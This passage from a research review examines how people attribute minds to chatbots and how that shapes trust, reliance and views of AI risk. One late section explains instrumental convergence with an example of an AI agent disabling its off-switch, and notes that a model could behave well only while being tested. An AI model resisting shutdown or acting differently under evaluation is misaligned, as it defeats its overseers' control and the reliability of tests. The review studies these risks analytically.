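Kang and colleagues did not use matched passages, which limits the conclusions they can draw about causes. A passage in which Claude recites facts probably differs in many ways from one in which it reflects on itself. They checked that the eight features did not overlap too much, but their lenient threshold would have accepted a feature whose score was almost 90 percent predictable from the other seven. A stronger test would give people two versions of one reply, identical except for a sentence such as "I notice that I am unsure about this".

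At the end of the survey, 46 percent of respondents chose one of the top two of five options for how likely it was that Claude 3 Opus had subjective consciousness. That is far above most of the figures for the public. But the respondents had just spent a long time rating AI passages for consciousness, and nobody had asked them the question beforehand, so the figure is not a sound estimate of what South Koreans believe.

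*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* proposes a "gate effect" to explain why language has so much influence. On this theory, people treat language, reasoning and self-reflection as a requirement for consciousness. They readily credit a system that seems to meet it with feeling as well, and they discount signs of pain in an animal that does not. The influence of self-reflection fits this account. The influence of knowledge fits less well, since a well-informed reply also shows command of language. The comparison by Caviola and Ladak also fits less well. Their participants rated an ant's feelings much higher than ChatGPT's, so although language may help a machine seem conscious, it clearly isn't enough.

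### Warmth, voice and the word "I"

Warmth makes a chatbot seem more human, but competence apparently does not. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. Fifty-eight people, mostly students, tried all nine combinations. On a seven-point scale, they rated the warmest version 1.31 points more human-like than the coldest. Raising competence from minimal to maximal did not significantly change human-likeness ratings, though it raised trust by 2.31 points.

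About three quarters of the effect of warmth came from the step from minimal to medium, and the step from medium to maximal was not statistically significant. If everyday chatbots are already moderately warm, making them colder would change how human they seem more than making them warmer would. Another 57 people tried versions that varied in empathy. Human-likeness scores were up to 0.49 points higher for a chatbot that seemed to share the user's feelings and up to 0.37 points higher for one that showed it had identified them.

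Competence may still affect how much understanding people attribute to an AI. Kadambi and colleagues asked about human-likeness, and a person could easily think that a more capable chatbot understands biology better without finding it more human.

Critics of humanlike design often object to chatbots calling themselves "I". In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) tested the pronoun's effect on 1,485 US adults. Participants clicked to send 20 prewritten questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to what they took to be an AI system. Its replies began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Half the participants only read the replies, while the other half also heard them in a synthetic female voice. Everyone then rated the system on five scales, such as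 from machine-like to human-like and from unconscious to conscious, for a combined score of up to 25 points.

The data come from a larger experiment with 2,165 people, which Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) reported in *Believing Anthropomorphism*. The later paper selected four generations of similar size. (The figure of 1,530 people, which also circulates, comes from an earlier abstract by Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*.)

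The pronoun "I" made no detectable difference to the total score. The voice raised it by about half a point, or 0.13 standard deviations. Neither cue significantly changed the rating for "conscious". The sample was large enough to give the experiment a good chance of detecting an effect of "I" as small as 0.15 standard deviations, so any effect of the pronoun alone is probably tiny.

That result is narrow because "I" appeared only in the opening phrase, before an impersonal answer to a question such as whether two medicines are safe together. In the Claude passages, a chatbot's descriptions of its own inner states raised perceived consciousness. Designers who replaced "I" with "the system" but kept such descriptions would probably change little.

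Age mattered more than either cue. Members of Generation Z, aged 18 to 26, scored 1.6 points below Baby Boomers in total and gave lower ratings for "conscious" than the sample as a whole. Both results held after the researchers adjusted for education, race, ethnicity and gender. The voice had much the same effect in all four generations. Generation Z's lower ratings are some evidence against the idea that young people are especially ready to see consciousness in AI, but these participants were judging a scripted question-and-answer system and might answer differently about a chatbot they talk to every day.

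The researchers also asked whether the system seemed like a real person, and analysed 400 of the written answers. People who had heard the voice were more likely to mention how robotic the system seemed. One said that the voice "sounded real", while another complained that it had no tone. People who rated the system as highly human-like more often mentioned the quality of its answers, while those who gave it low ratings more often mentioned a fixed belief about what machines can be.

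### The same reply with a different label

Labeling a reply as AI-written can make people feel less understood, even when the wording is the same. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) varied both the actual writer of a reply and the writer named on its label. Participants described a situation in their lives and rated how far the reply made them feel heard, which covers feeling understood, validated and valued. AI-written replies made participants feel more heard than human-written ones, but participants felt less heard when they thought a reply came from an AI, whoever had actually written it.

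*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. An LLM wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a human had. Those participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive than the other participants did. Their ratings fell when they suspected that the human had used AI. The label mattered most for replies that stressed shared feeling and care.

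These experiments control the wording better than any comparison of chatbots could, because participants read identical text under different labels. But a reader who learns that an AI wrote "that must have been so hard for you" may conclude that the writer felt nothing, and may also realise that nobody spent time writing it. That realisation could make people feel less valued even if they believed the AI had understood every word.

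It would help to ask participants separately how well the writer understood the situation and how much the writer cared. Researchers could also use a third label to tell participants that a person had picked the reply from a list in a few seconds. If that label lowered ratings as much as the AI label did, the missing effort would be the better explanation.

A person can feel understood by a reply and then change their mind after learning that an AI wrote it. Survey respondents who are asked "does ChatGPT understand you?" know the source from the start, so they may attribute less understanding to it than they would if they read its replies without knowing the source.

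### The words of developers and journalists

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized the use of mental vocabulary in AI programs, which he called "wishful mnemonics". Programmers would name the main part of a program UNDERSTAND, and the name then seemed to show that the program understood something. He suggested naming that part G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it did some part of understanding. He thought the programmer was the person most likely to be misled.

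"Attention", a term in nearly every account of LLMs, is a good candidate for McDermott's test. For each token, an attention step takes lists of numbers *v* that the model has computed from the tokens in the text, and combines them:

output = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *wₙvₙ*

The weights *w* add up to 1 and are larger for tokens that the model's calculations match more closely to the current one. Engineers could have called this step "weighted averaging". The name "attention" is a useful reminder that some tokens count more than others, but neither name is evidence about whether the model attends to anything as a person does.

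Commercial writing can go further. Among the real examples collected as a basis for the three videos, Replika's website advertised an "AI companion who cares" and is "Always on your side", while Grammarly, which sells writing software, promised faster and clearer writing without mentioning a mind. News writing can include both kinds of description. One New York Times article supplied the phrase "prediction machines" for the machine examples and an account of users who call Claude their best friend for the companion examples. Readers encounter the second description even though the journalist was reporting what those users say.

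The best evidence that such wording can change what people believe is the companion video, whose effect appeared in two samples nine months apart. The script was close to what companies publish, and it affected ratings of capacities that the video never mentioned. But it was far more explicit than most technical or news writing, which rarely tells readers outright that an LLM is a being who cares about them.

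There is much less evidence that single words matter. None of these experiments compared texts that differed only in saying "attention" or "weighted averaging", or "understands" or "processes". The closest test compared "I" with "the system" and found no difference. Videos that used machine or tool language instead of companion language did not lower attributions below those of people who saw no video, so writers who avoid mental terms may keep attributions from rising but not reduce them.

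It is also unclear how long any effect lasts. Participants gave their ratings within minutes of watching a single video, but people ordinarily read conflicting descriptions over years. Americans presumably read a lot between 2021 and 2026 about AI that "thinks", "learns" and "understands", yet belief in sentient AI stayed flat. That is hard to reconcile with a large, lasting effect of vocabulary, unless something else pushed belief down.

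Researchers could test this directly at low cost by taking a real news article about an LLM and writing a second version that replaces every mental verb with a plain one but keeps the facts, length and pictures the same. They would need about 392 readers for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is about half the effect of the companion video. Half the readers could give their ratings immediately and the rest a month later, though that would double the number needed. The ratings should include how well the LLM understands one named subject that neither version mentions, so that readers can't just repeat the article.

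## How attributions affect trust and reliance

A common worry about humanlike chatbots is that people who see a mind in one will trust it too much. Testing this means separating stated trust (how much people say they trust a system), advice-taking (how often they change their own answer to match the AI's when the two differ), and calibration (how closely their beliefs about a system's reliability match its actual reliability). Willingness to use AI is separate from all three, since someone can use a chatbot every day and check everything it writes. Tully and colleagues found that this willingness was higher among people who know less about AI.

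People's reported reliance on AI can differ from their actual use. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared people's predictions of how often they would use AI on a set of tasks with how often people actually used it. The average prediction was 33 percent and the actual rate was 47 percent. On the easy versions of the tasks, the figures were 20 and 38 percent.

A small example shows how to measure calibration. Suppose that a student judges 20 of a chatbot's answers. The student is 90 percent sure of ten, of which seven are right, and 60 percent sure of the other ten, of which five are right. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

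(10/20) × |0.90 − 0.70| + (10/20) × |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.15

The student's confidence is too high in both groups, by an average of 15 percentage points. A second student, who gives every answer a 60 percent chance of being right, has a calibration error of zero because 12 of the 20 answers are right. But this student cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, a separate skill that researchers call discrimination. They measure it by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which the person was more confident in the right answer, with ties counting as half. The first student scores 0.60 and the second scores 0.50, which is no better than chance.

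Models can be miscalibrated too. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that many familiar failures, such as confidently miscounting the r's in "strawberry", are mismatches between a model's confidence and reality. Users can also misjudge a well-calibrated model if its replies sound equally sure whether its internal probabilities are high or low.

### Rating ChatGPT's mind and taking its advice

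The 2024 follow-up by Colombatto and colleagues tested whether people who see more of a mind in ChatGPT also take more of its advice. The 410 US adults who rated ChatGPT's mental states also answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could switch to it. The advice came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy and format.

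Participants who gave ChatGPT higher ratings for intelligence took more of its advice, while those who gave it higher ratings for experience took less.

People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of .25), but they took slightly less of it in the quiz (−.10). The negative correlation may be due to chance, but a positive one is very unlikely, since the data were about 50 times more probable if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a consciousness rating mixes judgments of intelligence and experience, which correlate with advice-taking in opposite directions.

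People who said they trusted ChatGPT on the quiz took more of its advice (.58). But they reported their trust at the end, so some may have inferred it from how often they had just switched answers.

Use of other AI products also predicted advice-taking. Participants reported how often they used each product on an eight-step scale, from never to more than once a day. Each step up in companion app use went with 2.3 percentage points less advice-taking and a consciousness rating 4.5 points higher, or about 16 and 32 points over the whole scale. Each step up in the use of digital assistants such as Siri went with 3 points more advice-taking. Use of chatbots, the category that includes ChatGPT, did not predict advice-taking. These results do not support the fear that companion app users who see consciousness in ChatGPT will believe whatever it tells them, at least on questions about populations.

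### What the coefficients mean

The published coefficients are easy to misread. Let *I* be a person's average rating of ChatGPT's intelligence and *E* their average rating of its experience. The fitted equation for the percentage of conflicting advice a person accepts is:

advice-taking = *a* + 0.31*I* − 1.04*E* + 0.01*IE*

If *E* is zero, the last two terms disappear, and an intelligence rating 10 points higher is associated with about 3 percentage points more advice-taking (10 × 0.31). At the average experience rating of 12, the increase is about 4 percentage points.

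The figure of −1.04 looks much larger, and a reader might conclude that seeing feelings in ChatGPT matters three times as much as seeing intelligence. But the last term, called an interaction, means that the slope for experience depends on the intelligence rating:

slope for experience = −1.04 + 0.01*I*

The slope is −1.04 only for someone who rates ChatGPT's intelligence at zero. Nobody did, because the scale started at 1.

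| Intelligence rating | Change in advice-taking for 10 more points of experience |
|---|---|
| 0 (not on the scale) | −10.4 points |
| 30 | −7.4 points |
| 59 (the average) | −4.5 points |
| 90 | −1.4 points |

Even these figures are rough, because the published 0.01 is rounded. The unrounded value could be between 0.005 and 0.015, so the change at the average intelligence rating could be anywhere from −7.5 to −1.5 points before allowing for sampling error. The interaction was also not statistically significant in this analysis (*p* = .171), although a second analysis of every individual choice supported it strongly. Readers who doubt the interaction cannot drop it and keep the −1.04, because the analysis estimated all the coefficients together. They would have to fit a new equation without it to the public data.

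### Advice that did not help

Participants' scores hardly changed after they saw the advice, rising from 62.7 percent to 63.1 percent. The advice was right 62.5 percent of the time, so it was no more accurate than the participants' initial answers.

Participants could still have benefited from the advice. It conflicted with their answers on 39 percent of the questions, and because each question had two options, either the participant or the advice was right in every conflict. Participants and the advice were about equally accurate overall, so each must have been right in about half of these conflicts. A participant who switched only when the advice was right would have answered about 82 percent of the questions correctly.

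Participants switched in 58 percent of the conflicts. Their tiny gain implies that they accepted about 60 percent of the right advice and 57 percent of the wrong advice, so they could barely tell the two apart. People who received more accurate advice did not accept significantly more of it. Acceptance also did not fall as the quiz went on. It was 57 percent in the first half and 60 percent in the second.

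This is a failure of calibration, but it may have been a reasonable one. Nobody told participants which answers were right, so they could judge the advice only by their own knowledge. Each participant's advice came from one of ten earlier quiz-takers, who may not have differed much in accuracy. The real ChatGPT would probably have given more accurate answers about populations than these ten people did. A participant who relied on ChatGPT because it had been right before was following a sensible rule, but the researchers had replaced its advice with a quiz-taker's answers.

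### What the correlations leave open

The study measured people's ratings without trying to change them, so it cannot show that seeing intelligence in ChatGPT makes people take its advice. People who know little geography may change their answers often and also be easily impressed by a chatbot that seems to know the subject. Taking advice could also have raised the ratings among the half of the sample who took the quiz first, since people who had accepted a lot of advice might justify this by rating ChatGPT as intelligent.

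A few participants clicking at random could also have produced the negative link with experience. Such a participant would rate experience at about 50, far above the average of 12, and would switch about half the time, slightly below the average of 58 percent. However, the study's memory check should have excluded most of these participants.

Experiments provide better evidence about causes, though they mostly measure stated trust. Kadambi and colleagues found that participants trusted a chatbot much more when it was competent, and that raising its warmth increased trust by 0.60 points on a seven-point scale. Trust rose by about half a point when a chatbot showed it had identified the user's feelings, but did not detectably change when it seemed to share them. This resembles the pattern in the quiz, where attributing intelligence to the AI was associated with more reliance and attributing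 experience was not. But a more competent chatbot also gives better replies, so people may have trusted the replies because they were good, without first judging the chatbot's mind.

Changing people's attributions without changing the model's replies had less effect. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, the companion video did not increase reliance, and only the machine video made people warier of contradictory replies.

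The type of advice may matter too. Someone deciding whether to leave a partner might want an adviser who seems to know what heartbreak is like. For such decisions, people who give an AI higher experience ratings could also be more likely to take its advice. The quiz contained only factual questions, so its results can't be used to test this.

### From one answer to general competence

Most users cannot test a chatbot on everything they might ask it, so they use the answers they have seen to infer how well it will answer other questions. This kind of inference often works with people, because someone who can solve college physics problems can nearly always do arithmetic.

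*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examined how people generalise from one LLM answer to another. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed LLM would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer did not change people's expectations about the second. When people did generalise, they did so in predictable ways, and errors influenced them more than successes. A program trained on the judgments estimated that people would change their minds 46 percent of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one.

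These inferences can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose that *h*(*x*) is the share of a user's requests that consist of question *x*, and that *t*(*x*) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. The accuracy the user gets is:

accuracy in use = Σ *h*(*x*)*t*(*x*)

A user who tries a model that can do only arithmetic learns its limits, asks it only for arithmetic and gets 100 percent correct answers. A second model can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. The user sees it solve a hard calculus problem, assumes it can do all mathematics and divides requests equally among the three subjects. Only two thirds of its answers are correct, although it is more capable than the first model.

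Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models with the expectations people would form about them. GPT-4 matched those expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally. It matched them worst when the researchers weighted errors heavily, as someone would if they used the model only when 99 percent sure of it. But the gap in the second comparison was small. At that weighting, the score is almost entirely the average doubt people would have about questions the model gets wrong, which was about 38 percent for GPT-4 and 39 percent for Alpaca, the weakest-looking of the eight. People would have been far too confident about both, so the result mainly shows that people failed to anticipate errors by any of the models.

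Part of the problem may be that people use themselves as a guide, as Epley and colleagues' theory of anthropomorphism would predict. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose in a series of decision problems. On average, their predictions were much closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, and keep expecting this after seeing evidence against it.

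Someone who thinks "it understood my tax question, so it will understand my contract" is making this kind of inference. They are treating understanding as a general property of the system, when their evidence concerns only the tax question. Newer models make fewer elementary mistakes than the ones in these studies, but their abilities remain uneven. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), users still routinely see a correct answer to one prompt and a plausible, confident but wrong answer to a similar one.

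*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI's errors on easy tasks did not reduce reliance significantly more than its errors on hard ones, although a human who failed at something easy would seem generally incompetent. In the study, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. They then bid real money for the chance to use it. More errors lowered the bids, which averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones. Earlier studies had found that errors on easy tasks did more damage to people's estimates of accuracy. Participants in this study saw a summary of the tool's results, which may have made its error rate so clear that they had little need to infer anything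 from the type of error.

### Judging an answer by how it reads

Users who cannot check an answer often have only its wording to go on. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared what people can learn from the wording with what the model's internal probabilities reveal. Participants read an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers separately recorded the probability the model had assigned to its answer.

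On the discrimination measure, the models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, about the same as the first student in the example, who was only slightly better than chance. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but most of it did not reach the participants.

Participants were also overconfident on average, partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. Someone who had formed an accurate view of a chatbot from ordinary questions would have overestimated it here. The poor discrimination is harder to explain this way, because telling right answers from wrong ones doesn't depend on the overall success rate.

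Participants were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones, though the longer explanations did not help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An explanation can make readers feel that the system understands a subject without giving them a better reason to believe the answer.

### When people rely too little

Relying too little on AI can also make people's judgments less accurate. The professional forecasters studied by Logg and colleagues, for example, lost accuracy because they discounted an algorithm's advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar findings in medicine. Novice radiologists were more easily misled by wrong AI advice, but experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

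Wolczynski and colleagues gave 455 people eight personal-finance decisions to make, with an AI whose advice was always sound. When the AI advised on every decision, people who rated their own financial skills highly accepted its recommendation 38 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for everyone else. Because people rated themselves, the gap may reflect confidence more than skill.

The 38 percent also overstates how much good advice these people wasted. Each decision had two equally good options, and if a participant had already chosen one of them, the AI recommended the other, so rejecting that advice did not make their choice worse. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for whether people had started with a good option, but we still can't tell from the acceptance rate alone whether people were being stubborn or reasonably keeping a good answer.

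The bids in the diagram experiment suggest that people can rely too little on a tool they have just watched succeed. A successful diagram earned 50 cents, so if the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen, a chance to use it was worth about 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five. Average bids were 27 and 21 cents, respectively. Participants bid less for the less reliable tool, but only 6 cents less when it was worth 20 cents less, and they undervalued the most reliable version by the most. Some of this may be caution about money, or doubt about their ability to write a good request, since they had to write it themselves.

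### Feedback on accuracy

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether showing people when the AI is right corrects miscalibrated trust. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an LLM, which argued for an assigned answer. In the first three experiments, the LLM was GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the LLM always disagreed with the participant.

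| Fifth question | Feedback | Adopted the LLM's answer after four right answers | Adopted it after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant had confidently got right | No | 38% | 48% |

When people received feedback, they relied much more on the LLM that had been right, but without feedback, the LLM's record had no detectable effect on reliance. In the experiment with unsure participants and no feedback, people rated the accurate LLM as wrong less often than the inaccurate one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally.

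Trust mostly started high and fell after bad experiences. A fourth experiment, with feedback, compared GPT-5 with human advisers, whom participants knew only as "an advisor". When the adviser disagreed on the first question, GPT-5 persuaded 83 percent of people, compared with 50 percent for the humans. GPT-5 was then more persuasive with a perfect record than with a mixed one (90 percent against 55). The record made no significant difference for the humans (51 percent against 45).

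The table also shows that feedback can make people more likely to follow a wrong answer. In the last two rows, participants started with the correct answer to the fifth question, and the LLM always gave a wrong one. After four accurate answers from the LLM, 67 percent of participants who had received feedback abandoned their correct answer, compared with 38 percent of those who had not. Feedback taught people how reliable the LLM had been, and they then trusted it when it was wrong. In the terms of the earlier example, feedback improved their calibration to the LLM's record but not their discrimination between its right and wrong answers.

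Participants also had trouble judging why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, the consistently inaccurate LLM had been instructed to mislead participants, but those who had met it thought it about equally likely that it had made honest mistakes. This judgment about purpose affects whether people should rely on the adviser for another subject, because a mistaken adviser may do better there, while a misleading one may not.

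The results come from an unusually demanding test, in which the researchers told the LLMs to persuade people with any argument, including false ones. An ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake may concede when the user objects. The need for feedback is probably the more general finding, but it is harder to act on. A programmer can run a chatbot's code and see whether it works, but someone who takes its career advice may wait years for a result and never know what caused it. Users could test a chatbot on questions whose answers they already know, but this helps only to a limited extent because a chatbot's abilities are uneven, and success on those questions may not carry over to the ones they need answered.

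### Stated uncertainty and withheld advice

A chatbot's wording can also affect how much users trust its answers. Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure", and readers were more confident when the wording was more certain. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

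However, participants' own answers did not improve. They mostly lacked the knowledge to answer the questions themselves, so learning that the model was probably wrong did not help them choose a better answer. A warning is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask a colleague, but the experiment allowed neither.

Models' own probabilities are also a limited guide to which of their answers are correct. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that, on realistic factual questions, models' confidence usually scores between 0.70 and 0.85 on the discrimination measure. The paper illustrates this with a model that gets 25 percent of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5 percent by withholding the answers it is least sure of, the model would have to discard more than half of its correct answers, and it would answer fewer than 40 of every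 100 questions. Users might stop consulting a system that refused so often.

Withholding some advice can make people who are confident in their own skills more receptive to the rest. Wolczynski and colleagues' AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. In the last two decisions, when everyone received advice, confident people accepted 53 percent of it, up from 38 percent. Everyone else accepted 68 percent instead of 73, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the rise to lower mental effort, because confident people no longer had to weigh every recommendation against their own view.

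Another explanation is that the instructions made the advice seem better. Participants were told that the AI would advise when its input was judged beneficial, but it withheld advice at random. People who believed the instructions had reason to take the remaining advice more seriously, although it was no more accurate than before. A company could use the same method to increase reliance on a poor system. Selective advice can improve calibration only if the system withholds advice when it is more likely to be wrong, which again depends on how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

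## How attributions affect views of AI risk and policy

People's beliefs about what an AI system can do or feel may affect how much they fear AI and what they want governments to do about it. People who attribute agency to AI may worry that it will pursue its own goals and escape human control. People who attribute experience to it may want to protect it, or may feel threatened by it. People who deny that it understands anything may conclude that it cannot do much harm.

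### Why danger does not require consciousness

An AI system can do harm whether or not it feels anything. Suppose an AI agent has a long task, and there is a probability *q* that someone will switch it off before it finishes. If it can disable the switch, doing so raises its chance of finishing from 1 − *q* to 1, ignoring other ways to fail. A program that picks whichever action makes success most likely will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death, unless its designers have given it a reason not to. This is an example of what AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence, in which systems with very different goals tend to adopt the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, because these help with almost any goal.

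*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar argument about situational awareness, which is a model's ability to report facts about itself and recognise its circumstances. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only while being tested. Researchers can look for this in its behaviour without first deciding whether it is conscious.

An AI system can be dangerous without understanding anything in a demanding sense. If understanding is judged by ability, a model that recognises when it is being tested understands something about its situation. Someone who thinks understanding requires felt experience may deny this, but should still expect the same behaviour from the model. Denying that an AI understands is a reason to worry less only if it means that the AI lacks some dangerous ability.

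Some people think an unfamiliar kind of mind would be more dangerous than a humanlike one. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, includes five versions of one argument, made by four speakers. They argued that superintelligent AI need not be conscious or resemble a human mind, so it could have goals and methods that people cannot imagine. People would then fail to predict its actions, and it could dominate or harm them.

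Beliefs about consciousness could still affect how dangerous AI is. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues that an AI that believed itself conscious might decide that its own welfare outweighs humanity's. Philosophers use the term "utility monster" for a being whose potential happiness would justify sacrificing everyone else. The paper therefore recommends building AI that is provably not conscious, though it accepts that other safety problems would remain. However, the danger it describes comes from what the AI, or the company that runs it, believes, so an unconscious AI that everyone wrongly took to be conscious would pose the same risk.

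### Experiments on autonomy, feeling and threat

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* reports four preregistered experiments with 2,702 US adults, who read about a fictional office assistant called Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion can turn itself on at any time and abandons its calculations to read about wind. In the sentient version, Corion feels intense pleasure when a cool breeze enters the room. Other participants read matching descriptions in which Corion lacked these capacities. Everyone then rated how harmful robots and AI in general may be, on a scale from 1 to 7.

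The table gives each description's effect on perceived harm in standard deviations. For the last two experiments, it converts the published test statistic *F* and the sample size *N* into an approximate effect:

*d* ≈ 2√(*F*/*N*)

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy | Effect of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | None detected |
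| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | None detected |

Autonomy raised perceived harm every time, but the effect was small, averaging about 0.16 standard deviations when weighted by sample size. The average effect of sentience, calculated the same way, was at most 0.08 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. In the first experiment, the description raised ratings of Corion's autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100, but perceived harm rose by only about half a point. One likely reason is that participants read about a single mild-mannered assistant but rated the harmfulness of AI in general.

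The sentient Corion may have seemed threatening in the second experiment because people assumed it was autonomous. That experiment did not specify Corion's autonomy, and participants who read that it could feel rated it 37 points more autonomous. The later experiments described both sentience and autonomy explicitly, and the effect of sentience on perceived harm disappeared. The researchers favour this explanation but note that ChatGPT had appeared by the third experiment, which might have changed how people reacted.

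*Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* reviews evidence that people find humanlike robots eerie partly because the robots seem able to feel, not just because of how they look. People expect machines to plan and calculate, so agency rarely conflicts with their idea of a machine, but feeling does. This does not contradict the Corion results, since a person can find a robot eerie without thinking that AI will harm future generations.

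There is better evidence that attributing experience leads to moral concern. In the third and fourth experiments, sentience raised agreement that AI deserves good treatment by about 0.41 and 0.28 standard deviations, and autonomy raised it by 0.22 and 0.24. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* found a similar effect on behaviour in two games. In the dictator game, where a player decides how much of a sum to give to a partner, participants gave more to bots that seemed able to feel. In the trust game, where a player sends money to a partner in the hope of getting some back, they sent more to bots that seemed able to think and plan. Attributing agency to a machine can therefore make it seem a more reliable partner as well as a greater threat.

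Neither autonomy nor sentience had a consistent effect on support for bans. Autonomy did not change support in any of the three experiments that varied it. Sentience raised support in one experiment, lowered it in another and made no difference in the largest. But people who saw AI as more harmful tended to favour bans, with correlations between .45 and .58.

The effect on bans may have been too small to detect. If the correlation between perceived harm and support for bans were about .5 and entirely causal, a rise of 0.16 standard deviations in perceived harm would raise support by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The questions also matched the story poorly. One was about banning AI-enhanced humans, which has little to do with whether an office assistant turns itself on. In an earlier experiment that the researchers review, which used a more relevant question, describing a robot as autonomous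 raised support for halting robotics research.

### Tool or agent

Specialists also disagree about whether future AI will have goals of its own. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Most of the 1,090 people invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10 percent responded.

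| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare that we should care about | 57% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
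| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

Field found that the answers formed two clusters, which the study calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Respondents who expected AI to remain a tool tended to think that people could turn it off and that the risks are overstated. Those who expected AI to have drives for self-preservation tended to think that researchers should be concerned.

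The clusters group beliefs, not people, and many respondents held beliefs from both. Since 77 percent said researchers should be concerned and 43 percent said the risks are overstated, at least 20 percent agreed with both. The links between beliefs could also be weak, since Field counted any statistically significant correlation of .25 or more. At .25, one belief accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other.

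The survey is evidence that specialists who attribute agency to future AI worry more about it. It cannot show that the attribution causes the worry, and some of its statements are too similar to test this. For example, anyone who thinks that people can always turn AI off already has a reason to call the risks overstated. The belief that AI may have welfare correlated little with the other answers, so moral concern for AI seems largely separate from fear of it among these specialists.

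Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Among respondents who were familiar with scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But fewer than a quarter of the sample knew the concept well, so the 15 percent is only three or four people. Some of the respondents who knew it were probably safety researchers, who may have entered the field because they were already worried.

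Field also had respondents read either a warning about dangerous technology or an ordinary news article about AI, chosen at random. The warnings had no clear effect on their beliefs. This is weak evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity explains the scepticism, because one short passage teaches little and only 87 people continued past this stage.

Comparisons between professions are the least reliable part of the survey. Safety researchers gave the off-switch statement an average rating of 1.29 out of 5, while academics gave it 2.93. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, which implies that only seven rated the statements. Most had come through a single fellowship programme.

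### What polls on extinction measure

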